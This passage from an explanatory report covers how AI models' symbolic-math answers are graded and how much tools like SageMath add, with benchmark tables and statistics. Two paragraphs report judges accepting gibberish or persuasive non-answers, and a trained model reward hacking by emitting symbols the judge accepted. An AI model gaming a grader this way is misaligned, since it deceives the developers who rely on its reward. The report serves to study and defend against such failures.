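| 10% | 9.0% | 38.6% |

The judge's score of 75% is closer to the true score than the rule-based grader's, but only because the wrong answers it accepts and the correct answers it rejects partly cancel out. The judge reduces a 10-point gap between two models to 5 points, while the rule-based grader reduces it to 9. On very hard problems, most of the answers the judge accepts would be wrong.

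Developers have trained models specifically for grading. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained one, *xVerify*, on the answers of 15 models to questions from 17 benchmarks. GPT-4o labeled the answers, and people checked the difficult ones and the whole test set. The researchers also rewrote correct answers in equivalent forms so that xVerify would learn to recognize them. Its overall accuracy was above 95%, but the test included multiple-choice and classification questions, which are easier to grade than expressions.

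Huang and colleagues gave xVerify a harder test, using only answers that Math-Verify had not accepted. The 3-billion-parameter version accepted 78% of the correct answers, and 90% of the answers it accepted were correct. GPT-4o labeled the answers in this test and much of xVerify's training data, so xVerify and GPT-4o may make some of the same mistakes.

CompassVerifier is another model trained for grading. According to Gupta and Joshi, when graders in that project disagreed about an answer, it was usually wrong, which suggests that model judges are too lenient. One exception they describe is AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted only 2% of wrong answers in one test but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

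Some judges accept text that isn't an answer. Huang and colleagues took 471 problems and replaced the answers with a single symbol such as "{", with gibberish, or with phrases meant to persuade the judge. Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted 29.7% of the meaningless symbols and 61.6% of the made-up explanations. Larger models generally, but not always, did better. On the main types of attack, the 3-billion-parameter xVerify accepted at most 1.1% of the false answers. Huang and colleagues think this is because xVerify gives its verdict immediately, while the other judges usually write out their reasoning first, and the false answer can influence that reasoning.

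Commercial models can also accept text that contains no answer. Gupta and Joshi cite tests by Zhao and colleagues in which the submitted answer was only a punctuation mark or an opening phrase like "Thought Process:". On average, GPT-4o accepted 14.6% of these as correct and OpenAI's o1 accepted 6%, while Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6%. All three models date from 2024, so current judges may do better.

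These percentages are not false-positive rates for ordinary grading, because a model trying to solve a problem rarely answers with a single bracket. They matter more when developers train a model by rewarding every answer the judge accepts. In one of Huang and colleagues' experiments, the reward jumped after about 450 training steps, but the answers had become less accurate according to GPT-4o, which graded them separately. The model had learned to write single symbols or gibberish that the judge accepted.

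The safest method in these studies is to apply the rules first and send only the rejected answers to a judge. Huang and colleagues found that this raised the share of correct answers accepted by about 3 percentage points, while over 98% of accepted answers were still correct. Snopov and Magai used the same order. It limits the judge's influence, but the judge still receives every wrong answer that the rules reject, so it should be a judge that rarely accepts wrong answers.

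### Errors in the answer key

Even a perfect grader gives wrong verdicts if the reference answer is wrong. If a problem asks for all solutions of *x*² = 4 and the reference answer is only 2, the grader marks the correct answer, 2 and −2, as wrong and the incomplete answer as correct. Zhu and Kang collected answers that a grader had marked wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4% of these were correct, either because the reference answer was incomplete or because the grader had missed an equivalence.

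The largest recent correction concerns FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems written by mathematicians for the research group Epoch AI. A model submits its answer as a short Python function that returns an object such as a whole number or a SymPy expression. This avoids most of the trouble with extracting and converting answers, but not errors in the problems themselves.

Epoch AI had earlier estimated that about 1 in 20 FrontierMath problems contained errors. In May 2026, it announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had found fatal errors in about a third of the problems, which are divided into four tiers, with the hardest in Tier 4. After people had checked the problems, Epoch AI released a second version on June 12. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) includes a changelog.

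| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in the new version | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Of the original 350 problems, 147 (42%) changed. Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical" and reports that all scores rose with the new version, while the ranking of the models stayed similar.

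One would expect this if most of the errors had caused correct answers to count as wrong. A wrong reference answer lowers the score of every model that solves the problem, without necessarily changing the models' order. It also limits how high a score can go. If all 147 problems had had wrong reference answers, a perfect model would have scored 58% on the old version. The real limit was probably higher, since an error in the wording of a problem does not always change the answer. Scores on the old and new versions can't be compared directly.

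ASyMOB limits such errors by leaving far fewer answers for people to check. Shalyt and colleagues took 55 problems from existing benchmarks and competitions, wrote another 45, and added symbols to each by hand. A program then generated the other variants, for a total of 35,368 problems. However, if one of the original answers were wrong, the error would spread to about 350 problems on average.

Wrong reference answers are hard to tell apart from problems that are too difficult. In the SageMath study, none of the systems solved 11 of the 133 problems, with or without the tool. Snopov and Magai think these problems require deep theoretical insight. But the reference answers came from research papers, and a language model helped convert them into SymPy expressions. If a paper contained a misprint or the model made a conversion error, the grader would reject every correct answer, and the problem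 would look too difficult.

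## Measuring what the tool adds

A model's score with a tool shows how well the two work together, but not how much the tool contributed. To measure that contribution, researchers also test the same model on the same problems without access to code or a computer algebra system. If the model solves 60% of the problems with the tool and 50% without it, the gain is 10 percentage points. This difference measures the tool's effect only if nothing else changed between the two tests. In practice, the model with the tool often also has different instructions, different training or a much larger computing budget.

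### Early comparisons

In *PAL* (2022), a model writes its whole solution as one program. This method beat larger models that reasoned in prose, including Google's PaLM-540B, on 13 tasks, but the comparison can't isolate the tool's effect because the models were different. He-Yueya and colleagues came closer to isolating it on GSM8K by using Codex for both methods, and PAL scored about 11 points higher than prose reasoning.

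In *ToRA* (2023), the model could also react to the tool's output. The developers collected such solutions and trained models to imitate them. A ToRA model therefore differs from its base model in both training and tool access, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the tool's effect. Lin and Xu's experiment with Qwen3-8B has the same problem.

*Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter* (2023) reported a larger gain. GPT-4 solved 42.2% of the competition problems in MATH, and the version with Code Interpreter solved 69.7%. The paper describes that version as an improved GPT-4, so some of the 27.5-point gain may come from changes to the model. When the researchers told the model to check its answers with code, it ran more code and became more accurate, although the tool was the same. The wording of a prompt can thus change a score that people might attribute to the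 tool.

### Recent scores from the laboratories

Some developers publish scores for the same model with and without tools. The AIME figures below come from Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), which also covers a competitor's model. The figures for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many fields, come from a web page of the same name that summarizes Anthropic's test of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

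| Model and test | Without tools | With tools | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, AIME 2025 | 95.0% | 100% | Code |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, AIME 2025 | 87.0% | 100% | Code |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Humanity's Last Exam | 56.8% | 64.7% | Web search, web pages and code |

On the AIME, Claude gained 13 points and Gemini gained 5. Both models reached the maximum score, so the difference in gains reflects only their scores without tools and doesn't show that Claude uses code better. Gemini missed an average of 1.5 of the 30 problems without tools, so it could not have gained more than 5 points.

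The gain of 7.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam can't be attributed to symbolic computation alone, because Claude could search the web as well as run code, and could work through up to 3 million tokens. Many of the questions also have nothing to do with mathematics. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists the exam under "Agentic search". Symbolic computation may have helped with some questions, but it's impossible to tell how many from the totals.

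Newer models often have only one reported score. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, compared with 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. The table has no scores without tools, so the tools' contribution is unknown.

### FrontierMath

The same announcement gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of Epoch AI's collection. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%, Claude Fable 5.1 87.8% and Claude Opus 5 73.2%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the tier has 43 problems and scores normally cover only the 41 private ones, so 97.6% corresponds to 40 of 41 problems.

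Progress on these problems has been fast. When Epoch AI introduced Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to henry's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) on the technology site QbitAI. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, on the version before the June 2026 corrections. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. GPT-6 Astra's own score is below 100% because it missed a problem that another model, or another run, had already solved.

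Epoch AI's own tests allow tools throughout. A model can run Python any number of times within a limit of 1,000,000 tokens, and each run can take up to 30 seconds. The available libraries include SymPy, NumPy, SciPy, mpmath for high-precision numbers and NetworkX for graphs, but not SageMath. A model that reaches 660,000 tokens has to submit an answer in its next message.

OpenAI ran its own test, possibly with a different setup. The table labels the scores for Humanity's Last Exam "w/ tools" but not those for FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, OpenAI's earlier FrontierMath scores could differ from Epoch AI's because OpenAI may have used better supporting software, more computing per problem or a different set of problems. With only 41 problems, even small differences matter. QbitAI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 90.2% and OpenAI gives it 87.8%, a gap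 of one problem.

Neither OpenAI's table nor Epoch AI's standard setup has a tool-free condition, so we can't tell how much of the 97.6% is due to the model and how much to Python. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last unsolved problem, told Epoch AI's readers that AI systems had previously looked for numerical shortcuts, while GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own. Numerical shortcuts usually depend on running code. A solution like Pantone's may depend on it less, but only a run without Python could confirm this.

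### Fifteen systems with and without SageMath

In a July 2026 study, Snopov and Magai tested 15 systems on 133 research-level problems, both with and without SageMath. With SageMath, a system alternated between reasoning and running programs, with at most 15 tool calls per problem. It could also look up SageMath's documentation through a service called Context7. Without SageMath, it had to answer directly.

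The problems come from RealMath, a benchmark that turns theorems from recent research papers into questions. Snopov and Magai started with 633 problems and kept 300 whose answers SymPy could represent. They then had language models judge whether SageMath could help with each problem, for example by computing small cases or testing a guess. This left 219 problems, and they drew most of the final 133 from these while balancing the mathematical fields. The results therefore apply to problems where a computer algebra system already seemed likely to help, and the average gain would probably be smaller across research mathematics as a whole.

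The table shows the share of problems each system solved. The net gain is the number of additional problems solved with the tool, and code errors are SageMath calls that stopped with a Python error message.

| System | Without tools | With SageMath | Net gain in problems | Code errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 67.7% | 75.2% | 10 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2% | 73.7% | 10 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.7% | 72.9% | 15 | 31 |
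| Fugu-Ultra | 66.9% | 72.9% | 8 | 38 |
| Qwen 3.7-Max | 42.1% | 69.9% | 37 | 135 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.9% | 69.9% | 4 | 141 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.4% | 66.9% | 10 | 62 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.7% | 66.9% | 7 | 236 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 52.6% | 63.2% | 14 | 150 |
| GLM 5.2 | 53.4% | 62.4% | 12 | 139 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 57.1% | 58.6% | 2 | 323 |
| MiniMax M3 | 38.3% | 55.6% | 23 | 206 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 33.1% | 48.9% | 21 | 459 |
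| Grok 4.3 | 39.1% | 42.9% | 5 | 313 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 30.8% | 42.1% | 15 | 246 |

Every system did better with SageMath, by 9.7 points on average. The gains ranged from 1.5 points for Kimi to 27.8 for Qwen. One of the systems, Sakana AI's Fugu-Ultra, coordinates several models.

Weak systems' greater room to improve explains only part of the difference. Qwen and Grok started only four problems apart, but Qwen gained 37 problems and Grok gained 5. Snopov and Magai report that the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, gained 15.3 points on average, compared with 6.5 for the closed ones. The table gives an average of 13.3 points for the seven models that the paper treats as open-weight, and 15.3 is correct only if Kimi, which gained least, is left out. Even with Kimi included, the open-weight models gained about twice as much as the closed ones.

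### Where SageMath helped

The gain was largest in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, where the average solve rate rose from 41% to 60%. One of these problems shows how the tool can help. The task is to count the arrangements of the numbers 1 to 2*n* that restore the original order when applied twice, alternately fall and rise starting with a fall, and have no four entries that increase from left to right. The answer must be expressed using the Motzkin numbers, a sequence that begins *M*₀ = 1, *M*₁ = 1, *M*₂ = 2 and continues 4, 9, 21, 51, 127.

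GPT-5.5 first wrote a program that listed the arrangements for small *n* and counted 1, 2, 6, 14, 35 and 89. It then wrote a faster program to extend the sequence, and compared the results with combinations of Motzkin numbers until it found

*M*ₙ₊₁ − 2*M*ₙ₋₁ + *M*ₙ₋₃.

For *n* = 5, this gives 51 − 2 · 9 + 2 = 35, which matches the count. Ten numbers have 9,496 arrangements that restore the original order when applied twice. A program can test them all almost immediately, whereas a model working in prose would need a shortcut or a great many tokens. The model guessed the formula from data that SageMath supplied, as SageMath has no command that returns it.

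In other fields, average scores rose by 12.0 points in classical analysis, 10.7 in rings and algebras, and 10.4 in group theory. They rose by only 4.5 points in number theory, where the average was already high at 70%, and by 2.2 in partial differential equations. In probability, almost every system solved the same eight of nine problems in both conditions. Some fields had so few problems that one or two unusual ones could change these figures considerably.

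Good software for a field does not guarantee a gain. SageMath includes GAP, a specialized system for group theory, yet no model solved more than 44% of the group theory problems. The average rose because weaker models caught up, while GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with the tool. Scores varied more between systems in algebraic topology. With SageMath, Fugu-Ultra, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 solved over half of the problems, while seven models solved none.

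The CAS helped Qwen mainly on the 73 problems whose answers are expressions, where its score rose from 27% to 63%. GPT-5.5 gained at most 5 points on them, or about three problems, so at least seven of the ten additional problems it solved with the CAS must have had numerical answers. It was already good at manipulating expressions and apparently benefited more from being able to compute a number.

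Taken together, the 15 systems solved all but 11 of the 133 problems, and they solved four only without tools. Snopov and Magai write that the tool loop "destroyed" the solutions to the four. That is possible, since a model can spend its calls on a search that leads nowhere instead of using a theorem it knows. But each system tried each problem only once per condition, so chance is another explanation. Suppose that a hard problem has a 5% chance of being solved in any attempt, with or without the tool. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts without the tool succeeds and all 15 with it fail is

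(1 − 0.95¹⁵) · 0.95¹⁵,

or about 25%. A handful of very hard problems could therefore produce several such cases even if the tool did no harm.

### Failed calls and recovery

The systems' SageMath programs stopped with 2,547 error messages. The most common type was the TypeError (786 cases), which usually meant the model had given a SageMath function the wrong kind of object. SageMath distinguishes, for example, between the whole number 2, the fraction 2/1 and the constant polynomial 2, and some functions accept only one of them. Another 426 were AttributeErrors, which occur when a program tries to use a function or property that an object doesn't have.

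Most of the 664 NameErrors occurred because each call started SageMath afresh, so variables from earlier calls no longer existed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Fugu-Ultra never made this mistake, while DeepSeek V3.2 made it 151 times. The instructions may have contributed, since the system prompt in the paper does not mention that variables disappear, although the tool description may have mentioned it. Epoch AI also restarts Python for each call in FrontierMath, but it explicitly warns models about this in the prompt. Adding such a warning might prevent some of these errors.

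Grok 4.3 caused 248 of the 336 SyntaxErrors, which occur when code breaks the rules of the language. It repeatedly joined commands on one line with semicolons, including loops, which Python does not allow after a semicolon. Only 42% of its calls succeeded. Its gain of five problems is therefore weak evidence of how much SageMath could help a model of similar mathematical ability that wrote valid code.

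Error messages do not include timeouts. Each call had a 45-second limit, which 41% of Claude Sonnet 5's calls exceeded, mostly because the model tried to enumerate too many cases. The share was 27% for GLM, 25% for Kimi and almost 23% for Claude Opus 4.8.

The systems differed even more in what they did after a failed call. The next call succeeded 77% of the time for GPT-5.5 and 71% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but 38% for Claude Opus 4.8, 32% for Grok, 26% for GLM and 16% for Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet and GLM tended to retry slightly different versions of a calculation that was too large to finish, while GPT-5.5 more often switched to a calculation that worked.

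Snopov and Magai see recovery from failed calls as an important difference between effective and ineffective systems, but it can't be decisive by itself. Opus 4.8 recovered only about half as often as GPT-5.5 yet solved just two fewer problems, in part because it made few calls and so had few failures to recover from. Sonnet 5 had the lowest recovery rate and still gained ten problems, as many as GPT-5.5.

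These statistics also leave out programs that ran without errors but computed the wrong thing. With SageMath, GPT-5.5 still failed on 33 problems. It made only 35 code errors on the whole set and usually recovered from them, so most of its wrong answers probably had other causes.

### Short runs and exhausted budgets

Most runs either ended within three or four rounds or continued until the system had used all 15 calls. Claude Opus 4.7 needed a median of three rounds. DeepSeek V3.2 used all 15 calls on 90 of the 133 problems, DeepSeek V4-Flash on 89 and Kimi on 86.

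The four systems with the highest solve rates all had short runs, and those that usually used up the budget ranked in the lower half. GPT-5.5 and the two Opus models made fewer than 510 SageMath calls each, while DeepSeek V3.2 made 1,549. Snopov and Magai suggest that strong models work out an answer by reasoning and use SageMath to check it, while weaker models use it to search for one.

This fits the data, but a long run does not necessarily cause a failure. A model may keep trying when it can't solve a problem, so hard problems lead to both long runs and wrong answers. The field averages show the same pattern. Systems made 4.4 calls per problem in probability, where they solved 86%, and about 9 in group theory and algebraic topology, where they solved far fewer. Stopping a weak model after four calls would make its runs about as short as those of GPT-5.5 without improving its mathematics.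 An exhausted budget is still a useful sign that an answer may be wrong.

### What else changed between the conditions

Snopov and Magai kept the models and problems the same, and they describe the design as isolating the effect of feedback from the software. But they acknowledge as a limitation that the tool condition combined SageMath with documentation, a different way of prompting and a budget of repeated calls, so the gains can't be attributed to SageMath alone. The largest difference between the conditions was in the number of tokens.

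Systems used between 4.5 and 99 times as many tokens with SageMath as without it. Qwen had both the largest increase in tokens and the largest gain. It used about 2,300 tokens per problem without the tool, which is very little for research-level mathematics, and 230,000 with it. SageMath accounted for only 4% of the time Qwen spent on a problem, and most of the rest went into reasoning. Some of the 37 additional problems it solved may therefore have come from longer reasoning that did not require SageMath. Part of the increase in tokens may also be text that the model had to reread on each round, in which case its reasoning grew by less than the token count.

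The other systems give some support to this explanation. Qwen, DeepSeek V3.2 and DeepSeek V4-Flash had the three largest increases, all by a factor of at least 54. They gained 18.3 points on average, compared with 7.5 for the other 12 systems. But those three models also started with low scores and had more room to improve, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

According to Snopov and Magai, the number of tokens is not the bottleneck, because MiniMax used 16 times as many as GPT-5.5 and solved far fewer problems. This comparison between two different models shows that more tokens can't make up for a lack of ability, but it doesn't show how many more problems Qwen would solve if it could write 230,000 tokens without a tool.

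The instructions also differed. The tool prompt required the model to support each mathematical claim in its final answer with successful SageMath output or an explicit theoretical reason. It also recommended small, targeted checks and instructed the model to revise failed code. The tool-free prompt called for rigorous reasoning but had no comparable requirement to check every claim. The 2023 experiment with GPT-4 showed that an instruction to verify answers can raise accuracy even when the tool stays the same.

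Documentation probably matters less. Eleven of the 15 systems looked something up at most ten times in the entire study, so lookups can hardly explain their gains. Only DeepSeek V3.2 and DeepSeek V4-Flash used the documentation heavily.

### The missing control

A fairer comparison would include an agent without tools. It would use the same model in the same loop, with as many rounds and tokens as the SageMath version and the same instruction to check its claims, but it would do the checks in prose. If Qwen solved 60% of the problems under these conditions, 17.9 points of its 27.8-point gain would come from the larger budget and the different instructions, and 9.9 from SageMath. The published results are also compatible with a score of only 45%, in which case SageMath would account for nearly 25 points.

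Qwen could also have used the tokens from one problem with SageMath to answer the question about 100 times without it, and the researchers could have taken the most common answer. Repetition alone may not close the gap, since the small model that Bai and colleagues tested still did better with code when it had many attempts. However, that test counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, which is easier than choosing the right answer from a hundred.

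To compare a model with and without a tool on an equal budget, researchers have to decide how to measure the budget. Tokens are easy to count, but they leave out the computing time that SageMath uses, whereas a limit in dollars covers both. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave each of five AI systems $300 per problem to settle 68 open problems with proofs in the proof assistant Lean. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, solved two of them (3%). All five worked under the same conditions, so the study does not measure the effect of a tool, but researchers could apply the same kind of limit to a tool-free condition.

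Another useful control would replace SageMath with ordinary Python. Many of the operations in Snopov and Magai's study did not require a CAS. The most common was finding greatest common divisors, which appeared in 1,274 programs. In 1,041 programs, the model used a standard Python function to go through combinations. Programs also frequently calculated matrix ranks, factored polynomials and performed other algebraic operations, some of which are much harder to program from scratch. Without a Python condition, it is unclear how much of the gain came from computer algebra and how much from being able to run code at all.

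### Counting gains and losses

Even with a perfect control, the two percentages from such a study don't show how many problems the model solved only with the tool and how many only without it. GPT-5.5 solved 90 problems without SageMath and 100 with it. With SageMath, it may have solved the same 90 and ten more, or it may have gained 30 and lost 20. The net gain is the same, but the second result would be much weaker evidence that SageMath helps, and it would matter to a user whose problem was among the 20.

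Because the model tried the same problems in both conditions, researchers can compare the results problem by problem. Problems that it solved both times, or neither time, do not favor either condition. The sign test looks only at the others. If the tool made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like the toss of a coin. With *n* changed problems, of which the smaller group contains *k*, the two-sided *p*-value is

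*p* = 2 · [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *k*)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* problems from *n*. It gives the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, if the tool had no effect. For 12 gains and 2 losses, *n* is 14 and *k* is 2, so the sum is 1 + 14 + 91 = 106. Doubling it and dividing by 2¹⁴ = 16,384 gives 0.013.

Snopov and Magai report only the totals for GPT-5.5. The following splits are hypothetical, but each would produce the observed net gain of ten.

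| Problems gained | Problems lost | Two-sided *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.013 |
| 16 | 6 | 0.052 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.20 |

Researchers usually treat a result as statistically significant if *p* is below 0.05. The split of 12 and 2 would meet this threshold, and the split of 16 and 6 would narrowly miss it, although the solve rates are 67.7% and 75.2% in both cases.

A comparison that ignores the pairing treats the two conditions as if they used separate sets of 133 problems, and gives a *p*-value of about 0.17 for GPT-5.5, whatever the split. The paper's 95% confidence intervals also ignore the pairing, because Snopov and Magai calculated them separately for each condition. For GPT-5.5, they run from about 59% to 75% without the tool and from 67% to 82% with it. Their overlap does not mean that the gain is due to chance, because much of their width reflects which problems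 happened to be in the set, and both conditions used the same problems.

The paper does give enough information for two other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained seven problems and lost three, which gives a *p*-value of 0.34, so its improvement could easily be chance. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 16 and must have lost one, since its total rose by 15, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.0003. Its improvement is very unlikely to be chance, but the test can't show whether SageMath, the extra tokens or the new instructions caused it.

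All 15 systems did better with the tool. If each system had an even chance of doing better or worse, the probability that all 15 would change in the same direction would be 1 in 16,384. That figure exaggerates the strength of the evidence because the systems are not independent. They worked on the same problems, and GPT-5.5 and Fugu-Ultra had the same result on 90% of them. Still, such a general improvement is hard to explain by chance.

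Losses can also occur without any harm from a tool, because a model may solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro on the original version of the tier, one in the ChatGPT web app and one in Epoch AI's usual setup. The model solved six of the 48 problems (13%) in each run, but only four problems in both. To find out whether a tool causes such changes on particular problems, researchers would have to run the model several times with and without the tool and compare how often it solves each problem.

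## Testing whether success survives small changes to the problem

Repeated runs show how often a model solves one problem. Users usually have a slightly different problem, with other numbers or an extra symbol, and a benchmark with one fixed version of each problem can't show whether the model can solve such variants too. The fixed version and its answer may even have been in the model's training data. Researchers therefore also test models on perturbations, small changes to a problem that leave the method of solution essentially the same.

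Some changes that look small require different mathematics, so they don't test whether a model can still solve the same kind of problem. Shalyt and colleagues give the example of the integral of *x*²*e*ˣ, which is *e*ˣ(*x*² − 2*x* + 2). If *e*^(*Fx*) replaces *e*ˣ, the solver needs one extra substitution, and the answer becomes *e*^(*Fx*)(*F*²*x*² − 2*Fx* + 2)/*F*³. If *x*^(2*B*) replaces *x*², the answer requires the incomplete gamma function. A model that fails on this last version may still be reliable on integrals like the original.

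This kind of test became well known in 2024 through GSM-Symbolic, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the names and numbers in GSM8K's grade-school problems. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) summarizes their results as a fall in accuracy of up to 15% with new names and numbers, and up to 65% with an added clause that sounded relevant but wasn't. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning logically. The models they tested are long out of date, but researchers still disagree about what such falls mean.

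### How ASyMOB builds its variants

ASyMOB starts from 100 seed problems, which include integrals, limits, series and differential equations. One of them is the limit that WolframAlpha got wrong once it contained extra symbols:

(2 tan(*x*/2)/*x*)^(3/*x*²), with *x* approaching 0.

The researchers placed two to five symbols in each seed so that setting them all to 1 gives back the seed. The same substitution is a quick check on the new answer, and here it turns *Ae*^(*C*/4) back into *e*^(1/4). The table lists the variants of this limit.

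| Variant | Example | Answer | Number from this seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | The limit above | *e*^(1/4) | 1 |
| Symbols | *A* in front, *B* next to every *x*, *C* in the exponent | *Ae*^(*C*/4) | 7 |
| Numbers for all symbols | *A* = 17, *B* = 91, *C* = 57 | 17*e*^(57/4) | 11 |
| Number for one symbol, others removed | *C* = 838,310 | *e*^(838310/4) | 30 |
| Repeated random numbers | 100 sets of two- or three-digit numbers | *Ae*^(*C*/4) with those numbers | 100 |
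| One expression equal to 1 | Exponent multiplied by sin²(−*Fx*) + cos²(*Fx*) | *e*^(1/4) | 30 |
| Expressions equal to 1 for all symbols | Three different expressions in place of *A*, *B* and *C* | *e*^(1/4) | 120 |

The seven symbolic variants cover every way to keep one, two or three of the three symbols. The 11 numeric variants replace every symbol with a number of zero to ten digits, where "zero digits" means that every symbol becomes 1, which leaves the seed with some redundant 1s. The expressions equal to 1 come in five types, each with an easy and a hard form. A program can therefore put three different types in the three places in 5 · 4 · 3 = 60 ways for each level of difficulty.

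Nobody has to solve the numerical variants, because the program substitutes the same numbers into the problem and its symbolic answer. The program can also generate new numbers at any time, so a memorized answer doesn't help. Shalyt and colleagues recommend generating new numbers before testing each new model.

Longer numbers can cause trouble even when the method stays the same. A model can write *e*^(838310/4) as easily as *e*^(57/4), but the first number has about 91,000 digits before the decimal point. Python's floating-point numbers stop at about 10³⁰⁸, so a numerical check that worked for the seed problem would fail with an overflow error.

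A mistake in the program that generates the answers can spoil a whole family of variants. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) includes such a program for an olympiad problem about a triangle whose side lengths can vary. The task is to write a certain length as a fraction *m*/*n* in lowest terms and give *m* + *n*. The program calculates the length in floating point and then finds the closest fraction with a denominator below 1,000. For *BC* = 100, *CA* = 120 and *AB* = 30, which its constraints allow, the exact length is 12500/1781, so the answer is 14,281. Because 1,781 is above the program's limit, it uses 6815/971 instead and returns 7,786. A grader that used this answer would reject a correct solution. Exact fractions, such as SymPy's Rational type, would avoid the problem.

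### ASyMOB's results with and without code

Shalyt and colleagues tested 13 models on the latest version of ASyMOB, five of them both with and without code. The average success rate was 74.6% on the seed problems and 46.8% on the full set. In 15,840 of the full set's 35,368 problems (45%), expressions equal to 1 replace every symbol. These are the most cluttered problems, so the 46.8% average doesn't show how models handle a typical small change.

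The table gives the share of the full set that each of the five models solved.

| Model | Without code | With code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.5% | 69.5% | −9.0 |
| o4-mini | 78.1% | 76.1% | −2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.9% | 58.1% | +3.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.9% | 46.2% | −2.7 |
| GPT-4o | 16.8% | 35.3% | +18.5 |

In tests by Shalyt and colleagues, three of the five models did worse with code. The average change was a gain of 1.6 points, but without GPT-4o it was a loss of 2.6. Their abstract says that code tools "stabilize performance, particularly for weaker models", which fits GPT-4o well. The paper also describes tool use as having no effect on advanced models, which is roughly true of o4-mini but not of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

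Some of these differences could be chance. A model that solves one variant of a seed is more likely to solve the others, so Shalyt and colleagues estimate that the 35,368 problems provide about as much evidence as 1,440 independent ones. This raises the typical margin of error for each score from 0.5 to 2.4 points. By that standard, only the changes for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are clearly too large to be chance.

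The first version of ASyMOB, from May 2025, had 17,092 problems and a similar mismatch between its summary and its table. It reported an average improvement of 3.1% with code, and Ramanujan Machine, the research group behind ASyMOB, described the gains of the most advanced models as marginal. But Gemini 2.5 Flash's total score fell from 78.8% to 74.0% with code. GPT-4.1's total rose from 19.8% to 23.6%, while its score on the seed problems fell from 78.7% to 65.6%, apparently from 48 to 40 of 61.

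GPT-4.1's figures also show that a smaller fall from the seed score can overstate a gain in robustness. The fall shrank from 58.9 points without code to 42.0 with it, mostly because the model scored 13.1 points lower on the seeds when it used code. Its score on the full set rose by only 3.8 points. GPT-4.1's total without code is more than twice as high in the new version as in the old one, so totals from the two versions can't be compared.

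The instructions may explain why code lowered some scores. One prompt told the model to use Python, and the other told it to assume that it had no computer. The comparison therefore measures the effect of being told to use code, which may differ from the effect of being free to choose. A model that hands the whole problem to SymPy is also limited by what SymPy can solve. SymPy alone solved all the seeds but only 39.2% of the full set, which is far better than GPT-4o without code but only half as good as Gemini 2.5 Flash. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.0 Flash scored well above 39.2% without code and still gained slightly with it.

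The effect also depended on the topic. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell most on limits, from 92.2% to 79.4%. GPT-4o's score rose most on hypergeometric functions, a large family of special functions, from 16.3% to 49.6%.

### Consistency across versions of a problem

An average over variants may still not show which problems a model solves reliably. When ASyMOB repeated problems with different random numbers, the average variance in the results was 0.11 on problems that a model solved more than half of the time. A success rate of 87% gives that variance, so a model that solves such a problem with one set of two- or three-digit numbers might fail with about one set in eight.

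*SymPyBench* (Imani, Moon and colleagues, 2026) includes measures designed to test whether success survives small changes to a problem. It has 15,045 university-level physics problems, built from templates with variable quantities. For each template, a language model wrote a Python program that calculates the answer, using SymPy for the algebra and another library for the units. About 88% of the programs reproduced the original answer. The researchers kept only those, then reviewed the problems by hand. Versions of a problem differ in their numbers, wording or format (open-ended or multiple choice).

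The versions of one problem form a group, and three measures describe how a model does on the groups:

- The **consistency score** is the share of groups in which the model solves every version.
- The **complete failure rate** is the share of groups in which it solves none.
- The **confusion rate** is the share of groups in which it solves about half, between 40% and 60%.

Suppose that two models each try ten versions of five problems.

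| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Problem 2 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Problem 3 | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Problem 4 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Problem 5 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Accuracy | 26/50 = 52% | 26/50 = 52% |
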